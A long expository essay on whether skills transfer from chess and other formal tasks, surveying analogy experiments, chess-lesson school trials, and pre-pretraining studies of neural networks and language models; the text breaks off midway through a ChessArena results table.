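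Skill on the ordinary board doesn't extend to these positions, most of which don't fit on it. Each of the 64 squares can be empty or hold one of twelve kinds of piece, so there are at most 13⁶⁴ arrangements, or about 2²³⁷. An arrangement can therefore hold no more than 237 bits of a problem's description, or roughly 30 characters of text. Ordinary chess is also a single problem of fixed size. Aaronson estimates that playing it perfectly would take around 10⁶⁰ steps, which is far beyond any computer but still a constant. In theory, a gigantic table of positions and best moves would solve it, but that table would have no entry for a board with 200 squares on each side.

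A trained network is less reliable than the table, because it doesn't play perfectly even on the ordinary board. It relies on recognising what tends to work in positions like those it trained on, and the networks in the earlier tests made more errors even when the moves were merely random. A position that encodes a timetable would look unlike anything from a real game, and a slight misjudgement could turn a yes into a no. More training can't fully solve this. The time needed for perfect play must eventually grow faster than any polynomial in the size of the board, while the work done by a network that evaluates each position in a single pass grows much more slowly. Any such network will therefore get some positions wrong on large enough boards, however well it is trained.

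## Whether people who learn chess carry it over

A network trained only on chess has nothing to map its positions onto. People who learn chess also know about offices, fires and school mathematics, so they could in principle make the mapping themselves. Psychologists have tested whether knowing both domains is enough. Some of the most useful experiments don't involve chess, because they test the more basic ability to notice when something you already know fits a new problem.

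### The general and the tumour

Gick and Holyoak (1980), in *Analogical Problem Solving*, gave students a puzzle devised by the psychologist Karl Duncker. A doctor has to destroy a stomach tumour with rays. Strong rays would also destroy the healthy tissue they pass through, and weak rays would affect neither the tissue nor the tumour. The best-known solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions at once, so that they add up only at the tumour.

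Only 8% of students found this solution unaided. Another group first read about a general who wants to capture a fortress. The many roads to it are mined, and a large force would set off the mines, so he sends small groups down different roads to arrive together. The researchers told this group that the story might help, and 76% found at least the main idea. A third group read a story in which the general splits up his army to put on an impressive parade. The manoeuvre was the same but solved a different problem, and 49% found the solution.

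The students had to work out for themselves that the fortress corresponded to the tumour and the soldiers to the rays. The match isn't perfect, because the mines would destroy the army, whereas the strong rays would do the damage themselves. Evidently, once people know which two things to compare, they can find a useful match between distant subjects even if it has a flaw.

In a later experiment, students memorised the fortress story and two irrelevant ones for what they thought was a memory test, then tried to solve the tumour problem. Of the 12 students told that one of the stories might help, 11 solved it. Of the 15 given no hint, three solved it, but two of those three gave incomplete solutions and said they had not considered using the stories. The two groups remembered the fortress story equally well, so the students without a hint had the knowledge they needed but didn't connect it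 to the problem.

These groups were small, and the rate without a hint varies. It rose to 41% when Gick and Holyoak dropped the two irrelevant stories. *Surface and structural similarity in analogical transfer* (Holyoak and Koh, 1987) gives typical figures of about 10% with no story, 30% with a story and 75% after a hint, which suggests that only about 20% of people use the story unprompted. Bauernschmidt repeated the 1980 study in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory* and found that people who read the story but got no hint did no better than people who had read no story.

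Comparing examples helps, at least briefly. In *Schema induction and analogical transfer*, Gick and Holyoak (1983) tested whether people who see several analogous stories form a general *schema*, an outline of the problem and its solution that leaves out details such as the soldiers or the fire engines. People who read two such stories and described their similarities solved the tumour problem more often, both before and after a hint. In *Overcoming Contextual Limitations on Problem-Solving Transfer*, Catrambone and Holyoak (1989) tested how long the benefit lasted. The table's last column includes everyone who had solved the problem by the end, with or without the hint.

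| Preparation | Gap before the problem | Solved before a hint | Solved in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two stories, compared | None | 47% | 68% |
| Two stories, not compared | None | 16% | 74% |
| Two stories, compared | 30 minutes on another task | 11% | 71% |
| Two stories, compared | One week, different room | 7% | 47% |

After half an hour on an unrelated questionnaire, people's unprompted use of the stories had fallen to about the level expected of people who hadn't read them, but most could still apply them when asked. Catrambone and Holyoak did get people to apply the stories unprompted after a week, but they had to use three stories, ask detailed questions about what the stories had in common, and reword the tumour problem to make the shared feature more obvious.

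### Why a usable mapping goes unused

Gentner's structure-mapping theory explains which correspondences people prefer when they already have two cases in front of them. Retrieving the old case from memory is a separate step. Holyoak and Koh propose that each feature of a new problem activates memories that share it, and that a memory comes to mind when its total activation is high enough. A problem about a doctor, a patient and rays would activate memories of hospitals. A fortress shares the right relations with the tumour but almost none of its obvious features, so other memories come to mind first.

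One test used a problem more like the tumour problem, since it involves a laser, which resembles an X-ray far more than an army does. The laser has to mend the filament inside a sealed, expensive light bulb without breaking the glass. Among students whose psychology course had covered the tumour problem three to seven days earlier, 81% found the converging solution without being told that the earlier problem was relevant, compared with 10% of students from other sections.

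A chess player who is short of fire engines is in a harder position than the people in the experiments. The fork has the right structure, but a burning building will presumably remind the player of other fires. The player has seen thousands of forks, rather than one story in a laboratory, and that many examples probably do produce a schema. But all those forks happened on a chessboard, so the player wouldn't learn from them which features to ignore. The stories in the experiments were about both armies and fire brigades, and even then people mostly needed help.

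Being reminded of something isn't always an advantage, either. Gick and Holyoak asked students in two psychology classes to solve the general's problem for themselves before they saw the tumour problem. Many suggested sending small groups down a single road one after another. Of these, 42% went on to propose spreading the ray treatment over time, compared with 14% of the others. This does not work, because the healthy tissue still gets the same dose as the tumour. (The instructions asked for every idea, even rejected ones, so some of these students may have known that.)

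### What a chess master remembers

Whether chess skill carries over also depends on what a player has learned. In *Perception in Chess*, Chase and Simon (1973) showed a master, a good amateur and a beginner each position for five seconds and asked them to rebuild it from memory. In positions from the middle of real games, with 24 to 26 pieces on the board, the master placed about 16 pieces correctly, the amateur eight and the beginner four.

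When the researchers scattered the pieces at random, the master's advantage disappeared, and all three players did worse than the beginner had on real positions. A generally better memory can't explain this, since it would have helped on the random boards too. Chase and Simon concluded that masters see a position as a few familiar groups, or *chunks*, such as a castled king with its rook and pawns. If short-term memory holds about five items and each is a chunk of four or five pieces, a master can remember more than 20 pieces.

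The 1973 study tested only three players, and its result for random boards turned out to be slightly wrong. *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill* (Gobet and Simon, 1996) collected 13 experiments in which players saw random positions for at most ten seconds. The strongest group recalled more pieces than the weakest in every experiment except the 1973 study. The advantage on random boards is small. Players rated 400 points higher, roughly the gap between a good club player and a master, recall about one more piece from a random board and about five more from one from a real game.

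Sala and Gobet (2016), in *Experts’ memory superiority for domain-specific random material generalizes across fields of expertise*, combined studies from several fields and found a moderate correlation between expertise and recall of random material. They argue that scrambling leaves a few familiar chunks intact by chance, and that experts recognise more of them because they know more chunks. The Psychonomic Society's *Chunks amidst the ruins of Giuoco Pianissimo* adds that the effect was larger in music, probably because music is harder to scramble thoroughly.

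The correction makes chess knowledge look even more specific. The skill that remains on the random boards is recognising small groups of chess pieces. Players also recall a position less well when it is mirrored, even though mirroring keeps every attack and defence. If they remembered only those relations, mirroring should make no difference. At least some of what a master knows is therefore tied to particular squares, which have no counterpart in a hospital or a fire station.

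These experiments measure memory, so players could still have picked up a useful habit of thought, but there is some evidence against that too. Chase and Simon report that Adriaan de Groot, who devised the memory task, found that masters considered better moves than weaker players but found no gross difference in how many moves they considered or how far ahead they looked. Later studies have found that stronger players do search somewhat deeper, but much of their skill seems to come from recognising good moves, and that recognition depends on having seen a great many chess positions.

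### Chess lessons and school results

A habit such as checking each option before answering might still help pupils who never become strong players, and they could use it without noticing any analogy with chess. The obvious test is to teach children chess and see whether their other school work improves.

In 2016 Giovanni Sala and Fernand Gobet published a meta-analysis of 24 studies that compared pupils who took chess lessons with pupils who did not. On average, the chess pupils finished 0.34 standard deviations ahead, which would put the average chess pupil ahead of about 63% of the comparison group. The effect was 0.38 for mathematics and 0.25 for reading, and it tended to be larger in longer courses.

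Almost all the studies used a *passive* control group, whose members carried on with their usual lessons. Chess pupils get a new activity, an enthusiastic visitor and perhaps the idea that somebody expects them to do better, and any of these might raise their test scores for a while. An *active* control group gets a different new activity, so any remaining difference is due to chess in particular. In a review the following year, Sala and Gobet reported that better-designed studies tended to find smaller effects.

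They also ran two experiments with both kinds of control. In the larger one, with 233 pupils aged about eight to ten, one group had 25 hours of chess, another learned draughts and a third did neither. The groups did not differ significantly in mathematical problem solving afterwards. The other experiment used Go instead of draughts and again found no significant difference. It adds very little evidence, because with only 52 pupils, about 17 in each group, it could reliably have detected only a difference of around one standard deviation or more.

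The largest test took place in England. John Jerrim and colleagues evaluated it for the Education Endowment Foundation, a charity that funds trials in schools, and reported in 2016. They randomly divided 100 primary schools, with about 4,000 pupils, into two groups. In one group, children aged nine and ten had 30 hours of chess lessons from tutors supplied by the charity Chess in Schools and Communities. The other schools carried on as usual. The main outcome was the national mathematics test the children took a year after the lessons ended, and the two groups' scores differed by 0.01 standard deviations. There was no sign of a benefit in reading or science.

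Because the comparison schools did nothing special, the design should if anything have favoured chess. But the trial assigned whole schools, and pupils in the same school tend to have similar results, so the result is less precise than it would be if the same number of pupils had been assigned individually. If schools varied as much as English primary schools usually do, the margin of error would be roughly 0.15 either way. The trial is therefore strong evidence against an effect of 0.38 that lasts a year, but it could easily have missed one of 0.1.

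In a randomised trial in Bangladesh, published in 2021, Asad Islam and colleagues found some improvement in mathematics, but the evidence for it weakened once they allowed for the number of outcomes they had tested. Their clearest finding was that chess pupils were more willing to take risks almost a year later. If that holds up, it would be a case of something general carrying over from chess, though advocates of chess lessons usually promise better school work instead.

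### The defenders' replies

Thirty hours of lessons may be too little, since no child becomes good at chess in that time and a habit may take longer to form. But the more promising results in the meta-analysis came from courses of at least 25 hours or so, and the English chess lessons exceeded that. Nobody has run a comparable trial with several hundred hours, so a benefit from serious long-term study remains possible. A school would need to compare any such benefit with the effect of spending the same extra hours on mathematics.

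A better objection is that the results may depend on how chess is taught. Roberto Trinchero and Sala (2016) compared two kinds of chess lessons among 931 Italian pupils. Pupils whose trainers taught general methods for solving chess problems did better at mathematical problem solving than both the other chess pupils and the control group. But the two kinds of lessons had different trainers, so it is hard to tell whether the methods or the trainers made the difference. In Denmark, Michael Rosholm and colleagues (2017) studied classes that replaced one mathematics lesson a week with a mathematics lesson based on chess, and they tended to find positive effects. In such lessons, a teacher could point out how a question about the board is also a question about numbers. Like the hint in the tumour experiments, this would help pupils make the connection. A gain would therefore show that chess can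 be good material for teaching mathematics, but not that children who learn chess carry it over by themselves.

Defenders also argue that the English trial tested pupils too late and on the wrong material. Jerrim and colleagues had no test straight after the lessons, so they could have missed a benefit that faded within a year. A national examination also covers a lot of material, such as fractions and units of measurement, that nobody would expect chess to help with. Sala and Gobet's experiment with 233 pupils partly answers both points, because it tested problem solving soon after the lessons and still found no significant difference, but it was too small to rule out a modest effect. Ordinary chess lessons probably have little or no lasting effect on school results, though lessons designed around transfer might have a small one.

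### Why chess players score higher anyway

Many people know clever chess players and conclude that chess makes children cleverer. There is some evidence that chess players are cleverer than other people. Gobet and Simon wrote in 1996 that the few available studies had found no general superiority among players, but a 2017 meta-analysis by Sala and colleagues found that players scored about half a standard deviation higher than non-players on tests of cognitive ability.

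Selection could produce a gap of this size even if chess had no effect on ability. Suppose that in a school year of 100 children, 15 from the more able half join the chess club and five from the less able half do. If ability follows a normal distribution, the average child in the upper half is about 0.8 standard deviations above the mean, and the average child in the lower half is about 0.8 below it. The club's average is then 0.4 above the mean and everyone else's is 0.1 below, a difference of half a standard deviation when the club opens. Children who learn the game quickly may also enjoy it more and stay longer, which would widen the gap between those who keep playing and the other children.

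Random assignment removes this kind of selection because able children are equally likely to end up in either group. A result near zero from 100 schools is therefore better evidence about transfer than any number of comparisons between players and non-players.

Ability is also weakly related to skill among chess players. A 2016 meta-analysis by Alexander Burgoyne and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.24 between chess skill and fluid reasoning, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. Differences in reasoning would then account for about 6% of the variation in skill. The link was stronger among children than among adults. If years of chess steadily improved reasoning, the link might have been stronger among adults, who had usually had far more time to benefit. This evidence isn't decisive, because the adult samples included many strong players, who may all have been fairly able to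 begin with. But it fits the idea that reasoning ability helps people learn chess early on, and that they later improve mainly by learning more chess.

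## Networks trained on formal sequences and then given new tasks

A trial of chess lessons needs dozens of schools to make its two groups of children comparable. With neural networks, researchers can start two copies from the same random weights, train one on a game, and give both the same new task. Apart from chance variation between training runs, any difference in their results comes from training on the game. Researchers can also choose how similar the new task is to the game, and the most similar tasks use the same game.

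### New labels for old positions

A network that has learned the states of a game should easily learn anything else that depends on those states. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tests this expectation by examining a trained network's *inductive bias*, the kind of guess it tends to make about the remaining cases when it has seen only a few examples. The test measures whether those guesses depend on the true states.

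In chess, two lists of the same moves in different orders can lead to the same position. Suppose someone labels every position 0 or 1 by tossing a coin, then briefly trains a network on a hundred labelled move lists. If one of the two lists is in the training set with the label 1, a network that bases its output on the position will also output 1 for the other list. The labels are random, so there is no right answer for positions outside the hundred examples. The test therefore checks only whether the network gives the same output for lists that lead to the same position.

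Vafa and colleagues made 100 such sets of 100 examples, trained a separate copy of the network on each set, and collected the copies' answers to the same new sequences. Let φ(x) be the state that sequence x leads to, and m(x) the answer of a copy. They computed two scores:

respect = P(m(x) = m(x′)) for pairs with φ(x) = φ(x′)
distinction = 1 − P(m(x) = m(x′)) for pairs with φ(x) ≠ φ(x′)

A network that outputs 1 for every input gets a perfect score for respect and zero for distinction, so both scores are needed to judge a network. The researchers rescaled the scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is what an uninformative model would get.

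The experiments used Othello and a much simpler system, in which a walker moves along a line of up to five places and the sequence records each step left, step right or pause. The table compares two of the five network designs tested, before and after training on ordinary sequences from the same system. A transformer is the design behind current language models, and an LSTM is an older design that reads one symbol at a time and keeps a running summary.

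| Network | Line of five places: respect | Line: distinction | Othello: respect | Othello: distinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, random weights | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Transformer, after training | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| LSTM, random weights | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| LSTM, after training | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |

After training, both designs always predicted a legal step on the line, and their top predictions in Othello were legal about 90% of the time. Training clearly helped the LSTM with the new labels on the line. But for the transformer in Othello, training on games from a collection of 20 million left respect unchanged and lowered distinction, compared with the same model with random weights.

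The Othello scores come from 210 openings that play the same ten moves in different orders. Vafa and colleagues chose them so that a network couldn't succeed just by noting which moves had occurred. This choice makes the test demanding, but it also limits the scores to a small part of the game.

The trained networks tended to give the same answer for two different boards if the boards had the same legal next moves. When the researchers trained a network to output the whole Othello board, it often got some discs wrong, but the wrong board frequently allowed exactly the same moves as the right one. This makes sense for a network originally trained only to predict the next move. A chess network with the same tendency would treat the two positions in the earlier castling example as the same, because they have the same legal moves. It would then lack the information to tell them apart if a later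 task required it. In Othello, the networks that did better on the test also did better when they had to learn new functions of the board, such as which player has more discs.

### The force law of an orbit model

Vafa and colleagues used planets for their best-known example. Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses, which was enough to predict them very accurately. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force between the sun and each planet, F = Gm₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. His law also applies to other problems, so a network that had found it could do more than predict orbits.

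The researchers simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict each planet's next position. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the positions. They then trained it further to output the force on each planet, giving it the true force at 1% of the points in our own solar system. It predicted the forces at the remaining points poorly. A simple method that received the true masses, positions and velocities did well with the same number of examples.

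In a larger test with 10,000 solar systems, Vafa and colleagues used *symbolic regression*, a program that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers. It recovered Newton's law from the simple method's forces, but produced a different formula from the transformer's forces for each of five samples of solar systems. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't include distance. They conclude that the network behaves as if it builds a new law for each sample.

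Symbolic regression returns some formula even when the numbers are mostly error, so the five formulas probably don't correspond to five laws inside the network. The comparison was also a little unfair, because the simple method was given the masses and the transformer had to infer them from the orbits. But the training data included two known forces from each test system, which should have made the masses easier to account for. The poor force predictions are still good evidence that the network had no ready representation of Newton's law.

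Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame the way the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and treated each as a separate symbol. To a new network, two neighbouring intervals are as unrelated as two on opposite sides of the sun. Liu and colleagues examined the trained network's vectors for these symbols and found that they only partly reflected which intervals were close together. A circular orbit came out as four blurred clouds of points. A network can't compute a force that depends on distance if it doesn't have reliable distances.

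They trained new networks on the coordinates as plain numbers, and added some noise to the past positions so that the networks learned to tolerate small errors. The results depended heavily on how many past positions a network was given. With 100 positions, linear probes could read the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998, where 1 is perfect) and the forces less well (0.9). With only two positions, they could read the forces better (about 0.999) than the ellipse (0.9). Two points are too few to fit an ellipse, but the next position is approximately 2r₂ − r₁ + at², where r₁ and r₂ are the last two positions, t is the short time between them, and a is the acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass. A network given only r₁ and r₂ therefore has to compute a.

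The networks that saw 100 positions predicted orbits more accurately, but their representations were less suited to computing forces. Liu and colleagues also used simpler orbits, in which every planet circled a sun of the same strength. They used probes rather than the inductive-bias test, and probes can find a representation of the board that a network doesn't use. Their result therefore shows that a transformer can represent forces, but not that it would use that representation on a new task.

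### A withheld rule that is cheap to learn

Transfer within a game can also work very well. Marosi and Antal, whose chess networks partly inferred how to answer a check, also measured how quickly such a network learns the rest. They took networks that had never trained on replies to checks, then added those replies to the training. The networks that had progressed furthest on the rest of chess reached a set level of skill with less than 1% of the data that a network with random weights needed. (The figure rises to 3–7.5% if one counts the warm-up steps that restored the training program's settings.)

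Marosi and Antal tested whether a trained network would learn any added rule just as easily, using a control rule that swapped the names of the moves in a fixed but arbitrary way whenever the king was in check. The true rule and the scrambled rule were equally hard for networks with random weights to learn. Networks already trained on the rest of chess needed between 2.4 and 16 times as much data for the scrambled rule as for the true one. So a good part of the reduction in data came from what they had learned about chess.

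Answering a check is close to what these networks were already doing. They still output a move, and they have already learned how the pieces move and roughly which squares are dangerous for a king. In the Othello test, the new labels shared only the state of the board with the old task. A network that had learned many local rules about legal moves could easily add one for answering check, but still have no representation of the whole board from which to predict labels like those in the Othello test.

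### Brackets before English

Although a trained network can fail when given a different question about the same board, several groups have found that a short period of training on meaningless sequences helps a network learn from text. They call this *pre-pretraining* because it comes before pretraining, the long first phase of a language model's training.

Researchers use a program to generate artificial sequences, then briefly train a network with random weights to predict the next symbol in them. They then continue training the same network on ordinary text. They don't freeze any weights, so this training can overwrite everything the network learned from the sequences. For comparison, they train a network of the same design on text alone.

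Moving a network from formal sequences to text changes its vocabulary, so researchers must decide whether to keep the parts tied to the old one. A language model reads text as *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. It represents each token with a vector called an *embedding*, and an output layer turns the final activations into a probability for each token. Some researchers keep the embeddings and the output layer, so a vector that stood for a bracket now stands for part of an English word. Others replace both with random numbers and let the network relearn them from text, so only the layers in between carry anything over.

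In *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025) trained a network on sequences of brackets and kept the whole network for the new task. In one of their artificial languages the brackets are nested, as in ([{}]), so each closing bracket matches the most recent one still open. In another the pairs can cross, as in ([{])}. English has similar dependencies. In "the key that the men lost is", the verb "is" goes with "key" rather than the nearer noun "men".

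In networks with 160 million parameters, training on crossing brackets worked best. About 30 million tokens were enough, and training on brackets for much longer made the networks worse at English. Training on random strings was also harmful, and the same amount of extra training on English helped less than the brackets did. Hu and colleagues also generated imitation sequences that had the same frequencies of single brackets, pairs or triples as the real ones but didn't follow the matching rule. These helped less than the real sequences, so the networks must have gained something from the rule itself.

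They then looked in the network's *attention heads* for what it had gained from the bracket training. These parts of a transformer let each position in a sequence draw on earlier positions. After the bracket phase, they identified the half of the heads that mattered most for brackets, then trained the complete network on English before removing the other half. The remaining network predicted English better than networks from which they had removed heads at random, though not as well as the complete one. So the heads that had matched brackets still helped the network predict English after it had trained on hundreds of millions of tokens of English.

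A one-billion-parameter network trained only on English took 1.63 billion tokens to reach a certain *loss*, or average prediction error. When trained on brackets first, the same network reached that loss with 1.10 billion tokens in total, 33% fewer. Each bracket token replaced about 17 tokens of English.

### Automata and sorting

Cellular automata resemble grammar much less than brackets do, and that resemblance might be why brackets work. In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) used grids of 12 by 12 cells, each in one of ten states. A small network with random weights computes a cell's next state from its own state and those of its eight neighbours. Every sequence has a new random rule, so a language model can't memorise the rules and has to infer each one from the earlier grids in the sequence.

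The researchers trained networks of 400 million to 3 billion parameters on 164 million tokens of this kind, then relearned the embeddings and output layer while training on web text, mathematics or computer code. At the two larger sizes, training on the automata first usually reduced *perplexity*, a measure of uncertainty about the next token, by 4–6%, and the networks reached the final perplexity of the text-only networks up to 1.6 times as fast. Starting with 1.6 billion tokens of ordinary text, almost ten times as much, was less effective. The improvement on reasoning tests was uneven. With 32 attempts at each school mathematics problem, the share solved rose only from 36.6% to 37.9%.

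In *Procedural Pretraining*, Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) tried a wider range of sources, including programs that sort a list, reverse it or remove duplicates. The artificial tokens made up only 0.1–0.3% of the training data. Networks trained with them needed 55% of the usual web text, 67% of the usual code or 86% of the usual mathematics to reach the same loss.

The researchers also ran small experiments to find out which skills a model learns from each source. In one task, the model sees 30 markers, each followed by a value, and must then give the value of one marker. Models trained first on nested brackets reached 98% accuracy, compared with 10% without that training. Other sources helped with other tasks, such as addition. The benefit disappeared when the researchers shuffled the sequences. It also largely disappeared when they shuffled the trained weights within each layer,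 which keeps the sizes of the weights but destroys their arrangement, so the benefit depends on more than the sizes.

The two groups disagree about which of the transformer's layers produce the benefit. Lee and colleagues attribute most of the gain to the attention layers. Jiang and colleagues agree for code, but found that the *MLP layers*, which process each position separately, mattered more for natural language. The groups trained their networks on different artificial sequences, so both may be right about their own networks.

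### Whether the gain survives scale, and whether it is grammar

A head start could fade once a network has read enough text. Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, using networks of 500 million to 7 billion parameters and up to 100 billion tokens of text. They describe earlier work as limited to a billion parameters, although Lee and colleagues had gone up to 3 billion, with 98 billion tokens. But Yamaguchi's team compared more sources and more kinds of text than Lee's, and measured performance on ten tests of reading, science and common sense rather than loss alone.

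The main formal source was sequences of crossing brackets, on which the networks trained for 500 steps. Averaged over four mixtures of text, this raised the test score by 0.8 points at 500 million parameters, 1.4 at 1 billion and 1.3 at 3 billion. The gain is modest, since the 3-billion-parameter networks scored about 49 without brackets. Control networks instead spent the 500 steps on extra text from the mixture they would later train on. Their scores changed by −0.2, +0.4 and +0.2 at the three sizes, so the extra steps alone can't explain the gain.

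In longer runs, the gain persisted at 100 billion tokens. At 7 billion parameters, it averaged 0.6 points. On one text mixture, a 3-billion-parameter network with a bracket phase scored 62.3 after 63 billion tokens, while one without it scored 62.0 after 84 billion. Yamaguchi and colleagues count this as a saving of at least 21 billion tokens, or a quarter. The exact saving is uncertain because scores fluctuate during training and most comparisons are single runs.

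Hu and colleagues had suggested that training on brackets prepares a network for the hierarchical structure of language. If so, the network should be better at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. Yamaguchi and colleagues compared 12 combinations of network size and text mixture. The grammar score improved in nine of them, but in only one by more than the usual fluctuation during training. Another test measured how well the network predicts a list of nouns when the list appears a second time in a passage. That score improved in all 12 combinations, and in seven by more than the fluctuation.

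The study concludes that training on brackets teaches a network to retrieve items from far back in a sequence. Training on automata, which requires the network to find the same cell in the previous grid, produced a similar gain of 1.2 points. Training the network to remove duplicates from a list lowered the score by 7.2 points. The study attributes this drop to the task needing only a running record of the tokens seen, not their positions.

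Retrieval explains the results better than grammar does, but it doesn't explain all of them. In one of Hu and colleagues' artificial languages, the second half of each string copies the first, as in 123123. Predicting the second half seems to require retrieval from a specific place, yet training on this language didn't help with English. Hu and colleagues suggest that transformers don't learn the language in a form that works for longer strings. Training on removing duplicates did a lot of damage in Yamaguchi and colleagues' experiments but helped in Jiang and colleagues' experiments, which used short sequences and relearned the embeddings. Yamaguchi and colleagues kept all the weights. At four of the 14 points where they compared the longer runs, the average test score was higher with brackets even though retrieval was slightly worse.

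### Operations that need no mapping

It may seem odd that anything survives when researchers throw away the embeddings. A simplified attention head shows how it can. Let xᵢ and xⱼ be the vectors at a position i and an earlier position j. The head computes a score

s(i, j) = xᵢ · Mxⱼ

where M is a matrix that it learned in training, and position i draws most of its information from the earlier positions with the highest scores. If M is close to the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, the score is simply xᵢ · xⱼ. This is large when both positions hold the same token. For two different tokens with long random vectors it is close to zero, because such vectors are nearly at right angles. The head therefore finds earlier copies of the current token, whatever vectors the tokens have. With new embeddings for English words it can do the same for words.

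An attention head that had learned to link "]" specifically to "[" would lose that link along with the old embeddings. But looking up an earlier token, copying what followed it, or going back a fixed distance to the same cell of a grid doesn't depend on particular symbols. These operations have many uses in text. If a news story introduces a Dr Okafor, a network that later reads "Dr" can find the earlier "Dr" and copy the name that followed it.

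Operations like these belong with the habits a learner might take from chess, though they are much simpler than comparing candidate moves. They don't need a mapping like the one that let a rook stand for a meeting, because the network applies the same operation to new tokens without anyone deciding what a bracket stands for in a news story.

The random rules of an automaton are independent of the outside world, so by the data processing inequality a network trained only on them can't have learned any facts about it. The network still has to get those facts from text, but it can make better use of the text from the start. Yamaguchi and colleagues found that the gain from training on brackets fell from 1.9 points to 0.2 when they removed web text and left only code and mathematics. This is consistent with brackets mainly helping a network learn from text, although the ten tests also depend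 heavily on the kind of knowledge found on the web.

Ordinary text should eventually teach the same operations, so it is hard to explain why the advantage lasts for 100 billion tokens. The networks trained only on text may stay a little behind throughout, or the early training on formal sequences may lead a network to a better arrangement of its weights.

### Chess as the target and as the source

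This research mostly uses chess as the new task. In *Intelligence at the Edge of Chaos* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2024), an early study of this kind, researchers trained each network on one simple automaton made of a row of two-state cells. They then froze the network and trained only new input and output layers, so any skill in the middle layers had to come from the automaton. The new tasks were solving two kinds of puzzle with changing shapes and predicting the next move in strong players' chess games.

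Networks trained on more complex automata generally learned the puzzles in fewer rounds of training and predicted more chess moves correctly. Complexity here mostly meant how hard the automaton's output was to compress. But some chaotic automata, whose output looks almost random, were poor preparation for chess and the harder puzzles. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the best source is structured but difficult to predict. They also conjecture that creating intelligence may require only exposure to complexity, but a correlation across three tasks is limited support for such a broad claim.

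They also found a possible reason for the correlation. An automaton's next row depends only on the present one, so a network can predict it without using earlier rows. Yet the networks trained on complex automata attended more to the last ten rows. A chess record does require looking back, because the position depends on all the moves so far.

Training on language can also prepare a model for chess, as it did for Allie. Its developers started from GPT-2's weights and relearned only the embeddings. They acknowledge that it may seem surprising for weights learned from text to help with chess, and they point to similar transfers in other fields.

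There seems to be no published experiment that trains a network on chess first and ordinary text afterwards. A simple version would train one network on game records for 500 steps, and others for the same number of steps on brackets, extra text or the same chess moves in shuffled order. All of them would then be trained on the same text with new embeddings. If the network trained on real games did better than the one trained on shuffled moves, it would have gained something from the order of the moves. If the one trained on brackets did just as well, the benefit would have little to do with chess in particular.

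Chess records would probably help a little, because predicting the moves requires the same kind of retrieval. To tell which piece is on f3, a network can look for the last move that ended there, which may have been thirty moves ago. Random legal games might help more than human ones, since a network can predict many human openings from memory without tracking the pieces.

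## Language models trained on chess and other games

A language model has learned from text about chess, offices, fires and school mathematics before its chess training begins, unlike a network that starts from random weights. In principle, it could make the connection that most people in the tumour experiments missed. But this earlier training also makes any improvement hard to interpret. If the model solves more logic puzzles after chess training, it may have learned something from chess, or the training may have drawn out an ability it already had, which researchers call *elicitation*.

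Elicitation can greatly affect how well a model performs. Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters from the Chinese company Alibaba, can write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers or answer more directly. Its developers report that it solves about two-thirds of the problems in AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition, in its reasoning mode and about a fifth in its direct mode. Both modes use the same weights, so a lack of knowledge can't explain the difference.

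### Teaching chess to Qwen3-8B

*ChessArena* trained this model, in its direct mode, to play chess. The training began with *supervised fine-tuning*, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. About 12,000 examples came from the ChessGPT project and covered chess discussions and exercises in notation. Another 21,000 came from four stronger language models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each of these was an analysis of a position, a few hundred words long, that ended with a move. *ChessArena* kept an analysis only if Stockfish ranked the move among the best three, but didn't check whether the reasoning was correct.

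They then used reinforcement learning: a program scored the model's own answers, and training made the better ones more likely. The training went through 56,000 positions four times, and on each pass the model answered every position eight times. Each answer received

reward = 0.1 × format + 0.3 × legal + 0.6 × top

Each term is 1 if the answer meets the condition and 0 if it doesn't. A legal but mediocre move in the right format scores 0.4, and one of Stockfish's top three moves scores 1. The formula doesn't score the analysis before the move, so training changes the analysis only because some ways of analysing lead to better moves.

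The model learned some chess. Given a list of legal moves, it chose one of the top three 13.4% of the time before training, slightly less often than a program that picks at random (14.8%). This rose to 23.4% after fine-tuning and 40.2% after reinforcement learning. Without the list, the share of its moves that were legal rose from 9.8% to 87.6%. But it solved only 10.5% of chess puzzles, compared with 74.6% for the version of Maia that imitates weak club players. The researchers acknowledge that it may still depend on memorisation.

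In 2025, Dongyoon Hwang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to teach chess to language models, all of which also stopped improving far below expert strength. The researchers suspected that the models had learned too little about chess in their original training for reinforcement learning to make up the difference. Any benefit outside chess in these experiments therefore has to come from fairly weak play.

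### A jump on logic puzzles

*ChessArena* includes six tests unrelated to chess. ZebraLogic consists of puzzles about who lives where in a row of houses, with clues such as "the engineer lives directly left of the person with the Samsung phone." LiveCodeBench and BigCodeBench test writing computer programs, CruxEval tests predicting what a piece of code will do, and DROP tests answering questions about a passage, which often requires counting or arithmetic. The table gives percentage scores for five versions of the model.

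| Training | ZebraLogic | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | BigCodeBench | CruxEval | DROP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.90 | 18.61 | 25.19 | 41.32 | 73.25 | 85.15 |
| Chess fine-tuning | 30.40 | 15.43 | 27.48 | 41.40 | 68.00 | 82.83 |
| Chess fine-tuning, then chess reinforcement learning | 48.00 | 19.30 | 25.19 | 39.82 | 72.25 | 83.58 |
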